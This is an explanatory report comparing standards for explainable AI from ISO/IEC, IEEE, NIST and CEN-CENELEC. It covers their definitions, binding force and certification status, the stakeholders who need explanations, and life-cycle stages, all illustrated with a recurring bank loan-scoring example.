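# Standards for explainable AI and their relation to transparency and risk management standards

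## What do these documents mean by explainability, and what kind of documents are they?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI engineering concerned with making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The main standards documents on it come from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write AI standards through a joint committee; from IEEE, the engineers' association; and from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees whose standards support the EU's AI Act. Some of these documents set requirements and others only give advice, and they define the key terms slightly differently.

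Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine learning model and turns one applicant down. The applicant wants to know what counted against the application and whether paying off a credit card would change the result. The loan officer, who can sometimes override the score, wants to know whether to rely on it in this case, since the model may handle irregular incomes badly. An auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, what data the bank trained it on, and whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, calls an explanation outcome-based if it covers what happened in a particular decision, and process-based if it covers how the organisation governs the system across its design and deployment.

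### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines basic AI terms, partly so that other standards can build on it. National standards bodies, including those of Japan and Brazil, have adopted it word for word. The trade association ITI (2022) reproduces its definition of explainability: the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Explainability is meant to answer the question "why" without claiming that the decision was the best one.

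The more recent technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Because the definition refers to a "given" audience, the same system can be explainable to an auditor but not to a loan applicant. According to a note, explainability methods also include those that let people interpret a system for themselves. A short list of lending rules would therefore qualify even if no software produced an explanation from it. It is less clear whether the list would qualify under the older definition, which requires the system to "express" factors.

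TS 6254 adopts the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of system transparency, which is the property that appropriate information about a system reaches the relevant stakeholders. That information can include performance, limitations, design choices and data sources, though disclosing some of it can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. If a bank published all of this information about a lending model that nobody could understand, the model would be transparent in the ISO/IEC sense, but a rejected applicant would still not know the reason for the decision.

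The contents list of ISO/IEC 22989 has headings for explainability and transparency but not for interpretability. TS 6254 has the word in its title, but the thirty defined terms in the final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 do not include interpretability on its own. The closest entries are "interpretation", the result of a person understanding the reasons for a decision, and "intrinsic interpretability", a property of some models. The introduction to the published text acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term.

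The word "reasons" in the TS 6254 definition also has a technical meaning, which is broader than most readers would expect. According to the draft, reasons can be rationales or justifications. A rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation is either of these in a form that humans can understand. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of a postcode, but the bank's letter cites high debts, which would also have been enough for a refusal. The letter gives a justification, so it counts as an explanation, but the applicant pays off the debts, applies again, and is refused again. The definition does not guarantee faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model did, so a buyer has to ask for it separately.

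### What happened, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms differently. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk management framework published in January 2023, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. The framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose.

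If the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me?", the question is about explainability under ISO/IEC 22989 but about interpretability under the NIST scheme. NIST suggested addressing interpretability risks by describing why the system made a particular prediction, which an ISO/IEC reader would call an explanation. NIST also places "what happened" under transparency, whereas the ICO places it under outcome-based explanation. The ICO's process-based explanations, in turn, look much like ISO/IEC transparency.

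This can cost money if the bank's contract calls for an "interpretable" scoring system. A supplier who has read NIST could deliver an opaque model with a good letter of reasons, while one who has read TS 6254 might think of intrinsic interpretability and deliver a model simple enough to read. Both could say they had done what the bank asked.

Of NIST's three questions, "how" and "why" are hard to separate in practice. For a scoring model, showing how the points added up largely shows why the applicant fell short. NIST's definitions have also changed. A draft taxonomy from October 2021 (NIST, 2021) treated transparency, explainability and interpretability as matters of perception. Transparency concerned whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability whether they can use the output to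 make a meaningful decision.

*The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) compared the terms used in ethics guidelines, EU law and standards and found no common vocabulary. The OECD's ethics principles combine transparency and explainability, while the European Commission's expert group made explainability one part of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to information about "the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but scholars disagree on whether that means the reasons for one decision or a general account of the factors. The AI Act, still a proposal at the time, required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret" their output, but did not define "transparent" or "interpret".

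Most of the draft standards were closed to the public, so Schneeberger and colleagues relied largely on summaries and workshop notes. The workshop notes contained separate definitions of explainability for algorithms and for "policy", plus a long definition of interpretability that covered the system's objective, its reasons and whether it was working as stakeholders expected. Schneeberger and colleagues read selected texts without counting how often each usage occurs, and their study predates the publication of TS 6254. They guessed that the terms in standards were becoming more precise, which has proved right for explainability and transparency but not for interpretability. The final draft of TS 6254 leaves out the workshop's definition of interpretability and does not replace it.

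### Local and global explanations, and two kinds of black box

The terms for kinds of explanation are clearer. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard. Everyone starts at 600 points, loses 40 for a missed payment in the past two years and 60 if debts exceed 40% of income, and needs 520 to get the loan. The applicant loses points for both and scores 500. The scorecard is a global explanation because it describes how the model makes predictions in general. The applicant's two deductions are a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. The applicant can work out from them that avoiding either deduction would have been enough to get the loan, with a score of 540 or 560.

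A scorecard like this is also an inherently interpretable model. A person can follow its criteria and decision process from its structure, and the loan officer could do the sum mentally, an ability that the draft of TS 6254 lists as "simulatability". If the bank used a neural network with several million parameters instead, its engineers could print every parameter and still not understand how the network reaches its decisions. According to a note in the draft, a structure of that size does not usually count as intelligible.

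The bank then needs a post hoc explanation, which analysts build by studying the model after training. A typical example is a measure of how much each input feature contributed to this applicant's score. Post hoc explanations can be local or global, and analysts can produce them for readable models too. Because these explanations are separate from the model, they can be wrong about it. One way to check them is by what ISO/IEC calls "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This checks decisions rather than reasons, so the letter about high debts could pass for many applicants without mentioning the postcode.

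People call both secret models and incomprehensible ones "black boxes", and the TS 6254 draft usefully splits the phrase in two:

- A **closed box** is a matter of access. Outsiders can obtain only the system's outputs through software.
- An **opaque box** is a matter of structure. The model offers no intrinsic interpretability, whoever looks inside.

A model can be closed, meaning that outsiders cannot inspect it, or opaque, meaning that people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it, or both. A scorecard is closed if a vendor hosts it and returns only scores, even though anyone who saw the card would understand it at once. A neural network whose parameters the bank has downloaded is open but still opaque. An auditor needs the vendor's permission to see the scorecard, but needs an explanation method to understand the network, so anyone who complains about a "black box" should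 specify which problem they mean.

### What "shall" and "should" commit anyone to

The weight these definitions carry depends on the type of document they appear in. The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) use "shall" for a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that must be met without deviation to claim conformance. They use "should" for a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without excluding others. Neither verb creates an obligation unless something outside the document, such as a law or a contract, refers to the document.

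The same rules forbid requirements that nobody can verify, and give "sufficiently strong" as an example of wording to avoid. A clause such as "the explanation shall be clear to the applicant" would fail for the same reason, unless the drafters also specified a test for clarity. This is probably one reason why the documents specifically about explainability are guidance.

An International Standard is a consensus document that ISO or IEC has adopted. ISO/IEC can publish a Technical Specification instead when an International Standard may be agreed later but support is lacking, consensus is in doubt or the subject is still developing. ISO describes Technical Specifications as meant for immediate use and for collecting feedback. They may contain requirements and must not conflict with an existing International Standard, although competing specifications on the same subject are allowed. TS 6254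 contains few requirements, and the catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as setting out methods and giving guidance on when they apply.

IEEE SA, the standards arm of IEEE, distinguishes standards, which contain mandatory requirements, from recommended practices, which present the procedures IEEE prefers, and guides, which suggest alternative approaches without making a clear-cut recommendation. Its document on explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, is a guide. IEEE SA (2024) describes it as providing a "technological blueprint" for building, deploying and managing models, though guides are the least binding of these types. IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is a full standard, however. It sets out graded levels of transparency, as Schneeberger and colleagues noted, and leaves open which techniques developers should use to reach them.

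When CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their national members must also adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard, unchanged, in June 2023, and the 2022 British edition was renumbered to match. The renumbered edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A harmonised standard has more legal weight. It is a European standard made at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews it against the AI Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law it covers.

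EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard published in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the standard's citation on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*, which deals with logging, are more relevant to explanation but are still drafts. In May 2026 both went out for enquiry, the stage at which national members and other stakeholders comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft can be published directly after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote, and the comments are held for the next version. If that happens here, the published standards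 may closely resemble the May drafts.

### Which of them allow a certificate

ISO leaves certification to outside bodies, which need requirements to audit against. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) distinguishes ISO 9001, a management system standard that auditors can certify against, from ISO 26000, which only offers guidance on social responsibility. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023) warns buyers that offers of certification against ISO 20400, another guidance standard, "have no value". By the same reasoning, a vendor's claim that its scoring system is certified to TS 6254 or IEEE 2894 would have no value.

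ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency standard, is a full International Standard, but it specifies a taxonomy of information elements, the separate items of information about a system that someone could disclose (ISO/IEC, 2025). The catalogue description of CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) presents it as a consistent vocabulary for disclosures, without prescriptive steps for implementing them. The bank could reasonably say that its documentation follows the taxonomy, but the standard sets no requirements for a management system that a certifier could audit. EN 18286 does set such requirements, so an auditor can work with it, but it covers how a provider runs its organisation, not whether the applicant understands the refusal.

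| Document | Body | Type and length | Date | Status in late 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | IEEE | Standard | 2021 | Published | How transparent is an autonomous system, on a graded scale? |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | ISO/IEC | International Standard, 60 pages | July 2022 | Current; also a European standard | What do the basic AI terms mean? |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | ISO/IEC | International Standard (guidance) | 2023 | Published | How can an organisation manage risks from AI? |
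| IEEE 2894-2024 | IEEE SA | Guide | February 2024 (approval) | Active | What is an explainable system made of, and which methods suit it? |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | ISO/IEC | Technical Specification, at least 65 pages | September 2025 | Published | Which explanation methods serve which people, and when? |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | ISO/IEC | International Standard, 45 pages | November 2025 | Published; also a European standard | What information about a system can someone disclose, and to whom does it matter? |
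| EN 18286:2026 | CEN-CENELEC | Harmonised standard | July 2026 | Cited in the Official Journal | What quality management system does a provider need under the AI Act? |
| prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft European standard | May 2026 | Draft, sent to enquiry | How should a provider manage AI risks under the AI Act? |
| prEN 18229-1 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft European standard | May 2026 | Draft, sent to enquiry | What should an AI system log? |

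## What does the IEEE guide say an explainable system is built from?

According to free descriptions of IEEE 2894-2024, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the guide sets out three questions to settle about any explanation, three stages of development at which explanation work can happen, and a collection of methods and measures to choose from. This is looser than the plan of software parts and connections that its title suggests. IEEE sells the full text, but its scope statements are free, and *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for planning high-risk AI projects, summarizes the guide with page references.

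### From a bank's project to a guide

WeBank, a Chinese online bank, organised the working group's first meeting in the summer of 2020. China Daily (2020) reported that 21 companies and institutions took part, including Tencent, Huawei and the retailer JD, and that Lixin Fan, a scientist in WeBank's AI department, became chair. The newspaper called the planned document the world's first industry standard to solve the black box problem. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) describes a more modest plan, in which the group would define and classify explainable AI, specify application scenarios and set out ways to evaluate performance.

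By August 2023 the group had reached draft 9, which a catalogue lists as IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), at 51 pages. The IEEE SA board approved the guide on 15 February 2024, and IEEE (2024) released it on 30 August. An earlier version of the scope covered performance evaluation "in real application systems", and the AI Standards Hub still shows that version in its entry for IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The final scope is slightly weaker, covering only "performance evaluation of XAI".

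IEEE SA lists no active projects for the working group, so a revision does not seem to be under way. The 2024 text could stay on IEEE's active list until 2034, because IEEE takes a document off the list if nobody has revised it within ten years.

The document is a guide, so a supplier cannot fail to meet it. Its scope includes "the requirements of providing human-understandable explanations" in areas such as healthcare and finance, but these are needs for a designer to consider rather than obligations. Elia and colleagues compared the guide's concepts with those of their own scheme and concluded that the two align, even though the scheme arranges the stages of development differently. Nobody else can use the guide to overrule that conclusion, because it sets no binding requirements. A bank that wants something enforceable has to pick out individual suggestions and write them into its contract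 as requirements.

### Three questions and three stages

IEEE SA describes explainable AI as a field that "aims to make AI systems results more understandable to humans". This description gives designers a direction to work in, but it does not separate explainable systems from other systems, because almost any system could become more understandable.

According to Elia and colleagues, explainability in the guide depends on content type (what to explain), communication (how to explain it) and stakeholders (whom to explain it to). For the refused loan applicant, the content might be the two deductions that lowered the score, and the communication a short letter. A statistical report on the whole model would suit the auditor better. The three choices also limit each other, so if the bank is addressing the applicant, even an accurate chart of several hundred feature weights makes little sense.

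The guide then divides explanation work into pre-modelling, modelling and post-modelling, and this is where the data, the model and the user come in:

- In **pre-modelling**, developers assess the quality of the data, because it affects the quality of the explanations.
- In **modelling**, a developer can decide to build in explanation alongside the model, for example by using one that people can read.
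- In **post-modelling**, developers explain the trained model, and customers and AI subjects join in to evaluate the choice of explanation.

Suppose the bank's developers find before modelling that very few past borrowers had irregular incomes. They could collect more data. They could also choose a scorecard, which would show the loan officer exactly how income affects the score, or train a neural network and add post hoc explanations. If they do nothing about the shortage of data, the officer may get an accurate explanation of a model whose predictions for these borrowers are based on very few cases.

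Elia and colleagues disagree with the guide about the boundary between the second and third stages. The guide puts inherently interpretable models under modelling and post hoc methods under post-modelling. They put both in one explanation stage, separate from model development, so that the two kinds of work can go on in parallel. This is convenient for a neural network with an add-on explanation method but suits a scorecard badly, because the scorecard is both the model and the explanation. Elia and colleagues acknowledge that explanation and model development are more closely linked in such cases. The guide's order seems better for a bank that has not yet chosen between a neural network and a scorecard, because the choice comes up before any model is trained.

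### How the guide groups tools and matches them to scenarios

The stages can also be used to sort methods. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey that uses nearly the same grouping, starts with checks for bias and inconsistency in the data, followed by transparent model structures and modular components, and then explanations of trained models. An engineer can tell from this grouping when to apply a method, but not whether it works on a particular model.

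Elia and colleagues report that the guide's second grouping covers model-specific methods in depth. These methods each suit one kind of model architecture. For example, gradient-based methods for neural networks use the network's internal calculations to estimate how much the output would shift if an input changed slightly. The guide also describes data-centric methods, which improve the training data to improve the model's performance.

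Data-centric methods can improve a model without explaining its decisions. Suppose the bank adds 10,000 records of borrowers with irregular incomes and retrains its model. The new model may be more accurate for these borrowers, but a refused applicant knows no more than before about the reason for the refusal. Under the TS 6254 definition, the retraining alone would not make the system more explainable. A supplier could still truthfully say that the work followed the IEEE guide, so a buyer should ask what explanation the finished system gives.

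In the IEEE guide's measures of transparency, as Elia and colleagues summarise them, "simulatability" concerns how the model's behaviour changes with varying data. The TS 6254 draft instead uses the word for whether a person can do the model's calculations in their head. Engineers can vary the data and watch the output of a neural network with millions of parameters, though none of them could do its calculations mentally.

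IEEE SA states that the guide sets out types of methods and "the application scenarios to which each type applies". The free descriptions of the guide list healthcare and finance as example scenarios, but not the methods that apply to each. Elia and colleagues give their own healthcare example, in which a heatmap shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced a diagnosis.

Sorting by sector can only go so far, however. The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor all belong to the finance scenario and need different explanations. A radiologist and a loan officer work in different sectors but have much the same problem, which is whether to rely on one particular output. Elia and colleagues select methods by five characteristics, and sector is not one of them:

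- the purpose of the explanation
- whether the method works on any model or only one type
- whether the explanation is local or global
- the form of the result
- whether the method explains a finished model or changes the model itself

If the bank wants to tell applicants how much each feature counted in a single decision, using a method that works on any trained model, it can use this list to narrow the choice to LIME or SHAP, two widely used post hoc methods. Knowing only that the application is in finance would not be enough to make that choice.

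### P2976 and the attempt to define a pass mark

A different IEEE committee has set out to define which systems count as explainable. In February 2021 IEEE authorised its project, P2976, to produce a full standard with mandatory and optional requirements. According to the authorisation form for IEEE's *Standard for XAI*, the project is needed because numerous products are claimed to be explainable, but no standard offers a unified way to classify them. P2976 would define two classes, "partially explainable" and "fully or strongly explainable". Where the form asks about projects with a similar scope, the committee named a NIST draft and an online post from a web standards group, but not the IEEE guide, which IEEE had authorised in 2020.

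The original plan included an XML schema, a machine-readable template that fixes which fields a file must contain. The schema would describe the requirements for explainability, and the standard would help developers export an AI system from one implementation and import it into another. This would have given engineers a common format but no way to judge whether an explanation was good, because a schema check only confirms that a file has the right structure. A file listing a contribution for every feature could pass even if every number was wrong.

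The committee expected to have a draft ready for ballot in January 2024 and to finish that July, but in July the AI Standards Hub still listed IEEE's *Standard for XAI* as "pre-draft". In October 2025 the IEEE committee that reviews new projects recommended an extension to 31 December 2027. The list of decisions (IEEE, 2025) gives no reason for the delay. IEEE approved a revised authorisation on 4 November, and the project is now called the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It keeps the two classes, but its scope no longer includes the XML schemas, also without a stated reason.

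P2976 is therefore far behind schedule but still active. In late April 2026, the calendar on the working group's site, IEEE's *P2976 XAI*, showed no upcoming meetings. Until IEEE publishes the standard, a vendor cannot substantiate a claim to be "strongly explainable" under P2976.

Dropping the schemas may have made the project more manageable, but the classes are the harder part. The standard can't simply class scorecards as strongly explainable and neural networks with post hoc explanations as partially explainable, because a scorecard with 3,000 rules is beyond most readers, while a good explanation of one network decision might give an applicant everything they need. TS 6254 also ties explainability to a given audience, but P2976 is supposed to classify methods and algorithms as well as whole systems, and an algorithm has no particular audience until someone uses it. A single label would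 have to ignore some audiences, unless the standard also required the vendor to say who the label was for.

A narrower scope avoids some of this. IEEE's *Standard for Explainability Capability Evaluation of Anti-Fraud Artificial intelligence (AI) Systems*, another active project, covers evaluation methods, indicators and procedures for a single application, so its drafters can at least assume roughly what the system is for.

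### What an engineer can build from the guide

The bank's engineers could use the guide to write a decent design brief. They could list the audiences, decide what each explanation should contain and what form it should take, check the data, and choose between a readable model and a post hoc method before training starts. But they would struggle to write the software from the guide. Neither IEEE's scope statements nor the summary by Elia and colleagues mentions a division into software modules, a file format for explanations, an interface between the model and the explanation method, or a limit on response time. If the full text also lacks these specifications, two suppliers could both follow the guide and deliver incompatible parts.

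Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, show what a more buildable architecture looks like. It has five components:

- **User interface services** display explanations and turn users' actions into requests.
- **Explanation services** run the explanation methods.
- **Model services** give access to identified versions of the model, including its internal values where a method needs them.
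- **Data services** store inputs, reference data and past explanations, with version numbers.
- **Orchestration and governance** routes requests between the other components, controls who may see what, and keeps audit logs.

The components communicate through contracts that fix the content of each message. Labarta and colleagues built a demonstration system, SemanticLens, which lets people search an image model's internal units by typing words. Each search request identifies the model under study and the second model that interprets the words. The reply lists the internal units, each with a score for how well it matches the query, plus the highest and lowest scores so that the screen can colour them consistently. As long as both sides follow the contract, one team can redesign the screen while another replaces the search method.

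Versioning would matter to the bank if, for example, the applicant complained six months after the refusal, when the bank had retrained its model twice. To reproduce the explanation in the letter, the bank would need the old model, the applicant's data as they stood at the time and the settings of the explanation method. In X-SYS, the data services keep these records and link them to each explanation. An engineer who had planned only what to tell the applicant, and how, could easily overlook this record-keeping.

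Response time can also rule out an otherwise suitable method. Labarta and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction which found that a system has to respond within about one second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. If a post hoc method runs the scoring model 1,000 times per explanation, at 5 milliseconds a run, the loan officer waits five seconds for each one. SemanticLens avoids this delay by doing its slow calculations in advance. That works for a fixed model, but the bank cannot prepare explanations for applicants it has never seen, so it would have to use a faster method, run the calculations in parallel or accept the delay.

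X-SYS is far from a finished standard. Labarta and colleagues have demonstrated it in only one system, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it helps designers or works equally well outside image models. It gives limited guidance on security and privacy, and they report no systematic measurements of its speed under realistic load. Their comparison of earlier architectural guidance covers three works and leaves out the IEEE guide, even though that guide has "architectural framework" in its title. They chose the works selectively, so the omission proves little. A bank that used the design would still have to set its own response time targets and test whether the system met them.

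## Who needs an explanation, and at which stage of a system's life?

How quickly the bank has to deliver an explanation, and how long it has to keep it, depend on who will read it and when. Clause 6 of TS 6254 covers ten kinds of stakeholder, and clause 7 covers the stages of a system's life from inception to retirement. ISO/IEC sells the full text. The free sample includes the general part of clause 6 and most of its guidance on AI users, and the introduction gives goals for a few other groups. For the rest of the two clauses, only the headings are free.

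Researchers asked who needs an explanation well before ISO/IEC did. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) modelled the roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system, so that researchers could ask to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is interpretable. AI Singapore's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), a report on a roundtable of regulators, practitioners and academics, describes the field as still in the early stages of working out what information should go to whom, when and why.

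### What each stakeholder wants to know

ISO/IEC describes three typical objectives of AI users. They want reassurance that the system's decisions are appropriate and will do no harm, they want to be able to justify their own actions to others, and they want to understand the subject better. For example, a judge may have to decide whether to use an automated tool that scores bail risk, and may later want to know how reliable the score is in a particular case. A global explanation would help the judge decide whether to adopt the tool, while the individual case calls for a local one. A biologist looking for new causes of known illnesses in health data, however, has no individual decision to make.

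In the bank, the AI user is the loan officer, and reassuring the officer is a poor goal for an explanation. If the model handles irregular incomes badly, an explanation that reassures the officer about such a case does harm. The introduction to TS 6254 says that explanations can help users decide how much to rely on a system, which is a better goal. The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also acknowledges that an explanation can be too convincing, in an annex heading on "excessive persuasion" with a subheading on stakeholders' varying expertise.

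Developers use explanations to find and fix faults. They can change the system or decide not to deploy it, so a useful explanation for them refers to the system's inner workings, even if nobody else can follow it. Service providers may need explanations to show that they comply with the law. Policy makers want to know what explanation methods can and cannot do, so that they can write workable policies, and may have no interest in any particular model.

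For the other roles, the jobs themselves suggest what an explanation would be for. In the bank's case:

- A **platform provider**, such as the cloud company that hosts the model, wants to know whether a strange result comes from its own service or from the customer's model.
- A **system integrator**, who connects the model to the bank's application forms, wants to see which inputs affected a score. This would quickly show that the form was sending monthly income where the model expected annual income.
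- A **data provider**, such as a credit bureau, wants to know which of its records counted in a disputed decision, so that it can check them.
- An **AI evaluator**, who tests the model, wants to know whether it gets good results for acceptable reasons.
- An **AI auditor** wants evidence about many decisions, including old ones, to compare with the bank's stated rules.
- The **AI subject**, here the applicant, wants to know the reason for the refusal and how to change or contest it.
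- **Regulators** want to check whether the bank's account of its lending is true and whether the lending is lawful.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that regulators and auditors often require rigorous documentation and may want explanations that demonstrate compliance with legal, ethical and business standards. A chart that helps a developer find a bug is therefore unlikely to be enough for them.

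TS 6254 is confusing about whether a loan applicant counts as an AI user. The general part of clause 6 gives "an end user applying for a loan" as an example of someone who uses the system, but the examples under the heading for AI users are nearly all professionals, such as judges and doctors. If a bank treated the applicant as an AI user, it would find objectives such as justifying one's own actions, which are little help to someone who has just been refused a loan. The heading for AI subjects fits better, although that part must be short, because seven roles, from platform provider to relevant authorities, all start on page 8 in the contents list of the published ISO/IEC text.

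BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), which announced the British publication of TS 6254, blurs the roles further. It groups clinicians, financial advisors, policymakers, patients and individual users together as people affected by decisions, but a financial advisor who relies on a credit score is in a very different position from a customer who is refused a loan because of it.

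### When two readers want different things

Stakeholders' concerns differ but don't always conflict. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) called the communities' concerns broadly compatible but not identical, while *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes their interests as partially competing. Much of the difference is in the level of detail. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* contrasts a developer, who might study complex dashboards showing how a credit model performs in hypothetical situations, with a user, who might only need to hear that a late payment took some points off their score. A lender can serve both by producing two explanations. The ICO likewise advises fitting the detail and language to what the recipient already knows.

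The needs of a developer looking for a fault and an applicant contesting a refusal are harder to reconcile. According to ISO/IEC, an explanation for an end user can focus on the inputs that person can control, prioritising comprehension and control over faithfulness. The developer, however, needs a faithful explanation. Giving them different explanations can harm the applicant too, even though it seems sensible.

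The scorecard applicant lost 40 points for a missed payment and 60 for high debts. Suppose the bank's record of the missed payment is wrong. A letter that focuses on what the applicant can control would mention only the debts, because a missed payment can't be undone. The applicant might then spend a year paying down debts, even though correcting the record would have secured the loan at once. The developer would also lose, because the person best placed to spot the error would never hear about it.

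An applicant rejected by a bank needs to know what to change in order to pass next time, but to contest the decision they need to know every factor that counted, including those nobody can change. The same applicant may want to do both, and may not know which until the decision letter arrives. The bank could list every deduction from the applicant's score and mark the ones the applicant can change. This works for a scorecard with two deductions, but with a neural network that uses several hundred features, somebody has to decide which ones to leave out.

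Privacy creates another conflict, because an auditor may ask for the training records of past borrowers, who never agreed to let an outsider read their files. Producing a second explanation does not help, because the auditor needs the same information that the borrowers want to keep private.

### From inception to deployment

Clause 7 has two headings each for design and development, verification and validation, and deployment. One covers the explainability component, which is the part of the system that produces explanations or helps people interpret them. Engineers have to develop, evaluate and deploy this component like any other software. The other heading covers what explainability contributes to the stage itself, for instance by helping developers find faults in the model.

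The double view matters because the component can be wrong. Suppose it reports that the bank's model relies heavily on postcodes. If that is true, the developers should change the model, but if it is false, they would damage a sound model by changing it. They need to test the component before they use it to judge the model.

Much of the practical detail for each stage is in ISO/IEC 5338, the standard on AI system life cycle processes. An identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 5338 : 2023* (2024), is publicly available. The standard does not prescribe a particular life cycle. Stages can overlap or repeat, and a team can return to an earlier one, for example to design after poor test results.

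During **inception**, the bank decides what it needs and whether to use AI at all. It also agrees with each group of stakeholders on what explanation that group will receive. ISO/IEC 5338 calls explicit agreement on stakeholder requirements crucial and warns that stakeholders with narrow views can introduce bias. If the bank consulted only its loan officers, it might plan a fast on-screen explanation and forget the refusal letter to applicants. The result should be a set of measurable requirements, such as "every refusal letter lists all deductions of 20 points or more". ISO/IEC 5338 notes that some countries require an explanation when a lender denies credit, but it allows anything from a detailed explanation to a high-level description of the data and the type of algorithm. Such a general description would tell the applicant almost nothing about the refusal, so the bank should settle the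 level of detail at this stage.

In **design and development**, the team chooses a model and builds its explainability component. ISO/IEC 5338 treats interpretability as one aspect of choosing an algorithm, and says that the models that are hardest to interpret typically perform best. The bank should check whether this holds for its own loan data before giving up a readable scorecard. This stage produces a working model and documentation of how the team made it and why they chose it.

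Explanations can also help the developers at this point. ISO/IEC 5338 describes a model that was meant to recognise wolves but detected snow, because the photographs it learned from were all taken in winter. The standard's remedy is to collect test data from a different source. A heatmap highlighting the snow instead of the animal would have pointed to the same fault, possibly before anyone collected more photographs.

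**Verification and validation** are separate processes in ISO/IEC 5338. Verification checks whether the system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether it achieves its intended use in practice. Preece and colleagues used the same distinction to separate the concerns of different stakeholder communities. To verify the component, the bank's evaluators could run it on the old scorecard, where they already know the correct answer for the applicant (40 and 60 points). To validate it, they could show draft letters to real applicants. They could then use the tested component to check whether the model gets good results for bad reasons. The output is a test report with separate findings for the component and the model.

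The component is especially useful in this stage because ordinary code review reveals little about a machine learning model. According to ISO/IEC 5338, people can seldom judge whether a model's parameters are correct, even when they can read them. However, examples of validation seem scarce. None of the AI use cases reviewed in an annex illustrates the process.

At **deployment**, engineers move the model into everyday use, sometimes in a different format from the one they developed it in. They therefore need to repeat the component's tests on the production version. Otherwise the bank might give applicants explanations based on the laboratory model when a slightly different model had refused them. The output is a release record listing the model and component versions and the explanation method's settings. A manager can also review a sample of explanations before approving the launch.

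### From operation to retirement

During **operation and monitoring**, the system handles real applicants for the first time. The bank should follow up every complaint in which an explanation exposes a possible error. ISO/IEC 5338 notes that explanations can reveal errors as well as help people accept decisions, and it recommends that organisations report and assess all incidents. If three applicants in a week deny having missed a payment, the bank should check the feed from the credit bureau. The output is an incident report sent to whoever can correct the data.

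**Continuous validation** checks whether the model still works as conditions change. The inputs may start to differ from the training data (data drift), or the relation between inputs and the right answer may change (concept drift). The bank could compare the main reasons for refusal month by month. If high debt went from being the main reason for 30% of refusals to 50% while applicants' debts stayed the same, staff would know to check how the model treats debt. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the output of this stage is an entry in a validation log. ISO/IEC 5338 also applies the stage to systems that do not keep learning after deployment, whereas the example life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary TS 6254 relies on, links it to continuous learning. The bank should follow ISO/IEC 5338, because a fixed model can also go out of date.

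At **re-evaluation**, the bank asks whether the system and its requirements still suit their purpose. If the bank now wants to lend to small firms, for example, it reviews its list of audiences, since a company's accountant may want more detail than a private borrower. It then revises the requirements or records its decision to keep them. If it retrains the model, it has to test the component again, because a post hoc method that worked for the old model may describe the new one badly.

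**Retirement** brings back the conflict over privacy. ISO/IEC 5338 extends disposal to data that carry security or privacy risks, subject to any rules on how long the organisation has to keep them. But if the bank deletes everything on the last day of operation, an applicant refused the week before can no longer get a proper answer. The bank therefore has to decide which models, application records and explanations it needs for complaints that may still arrive, and produce a retention schedule with deletion dates.

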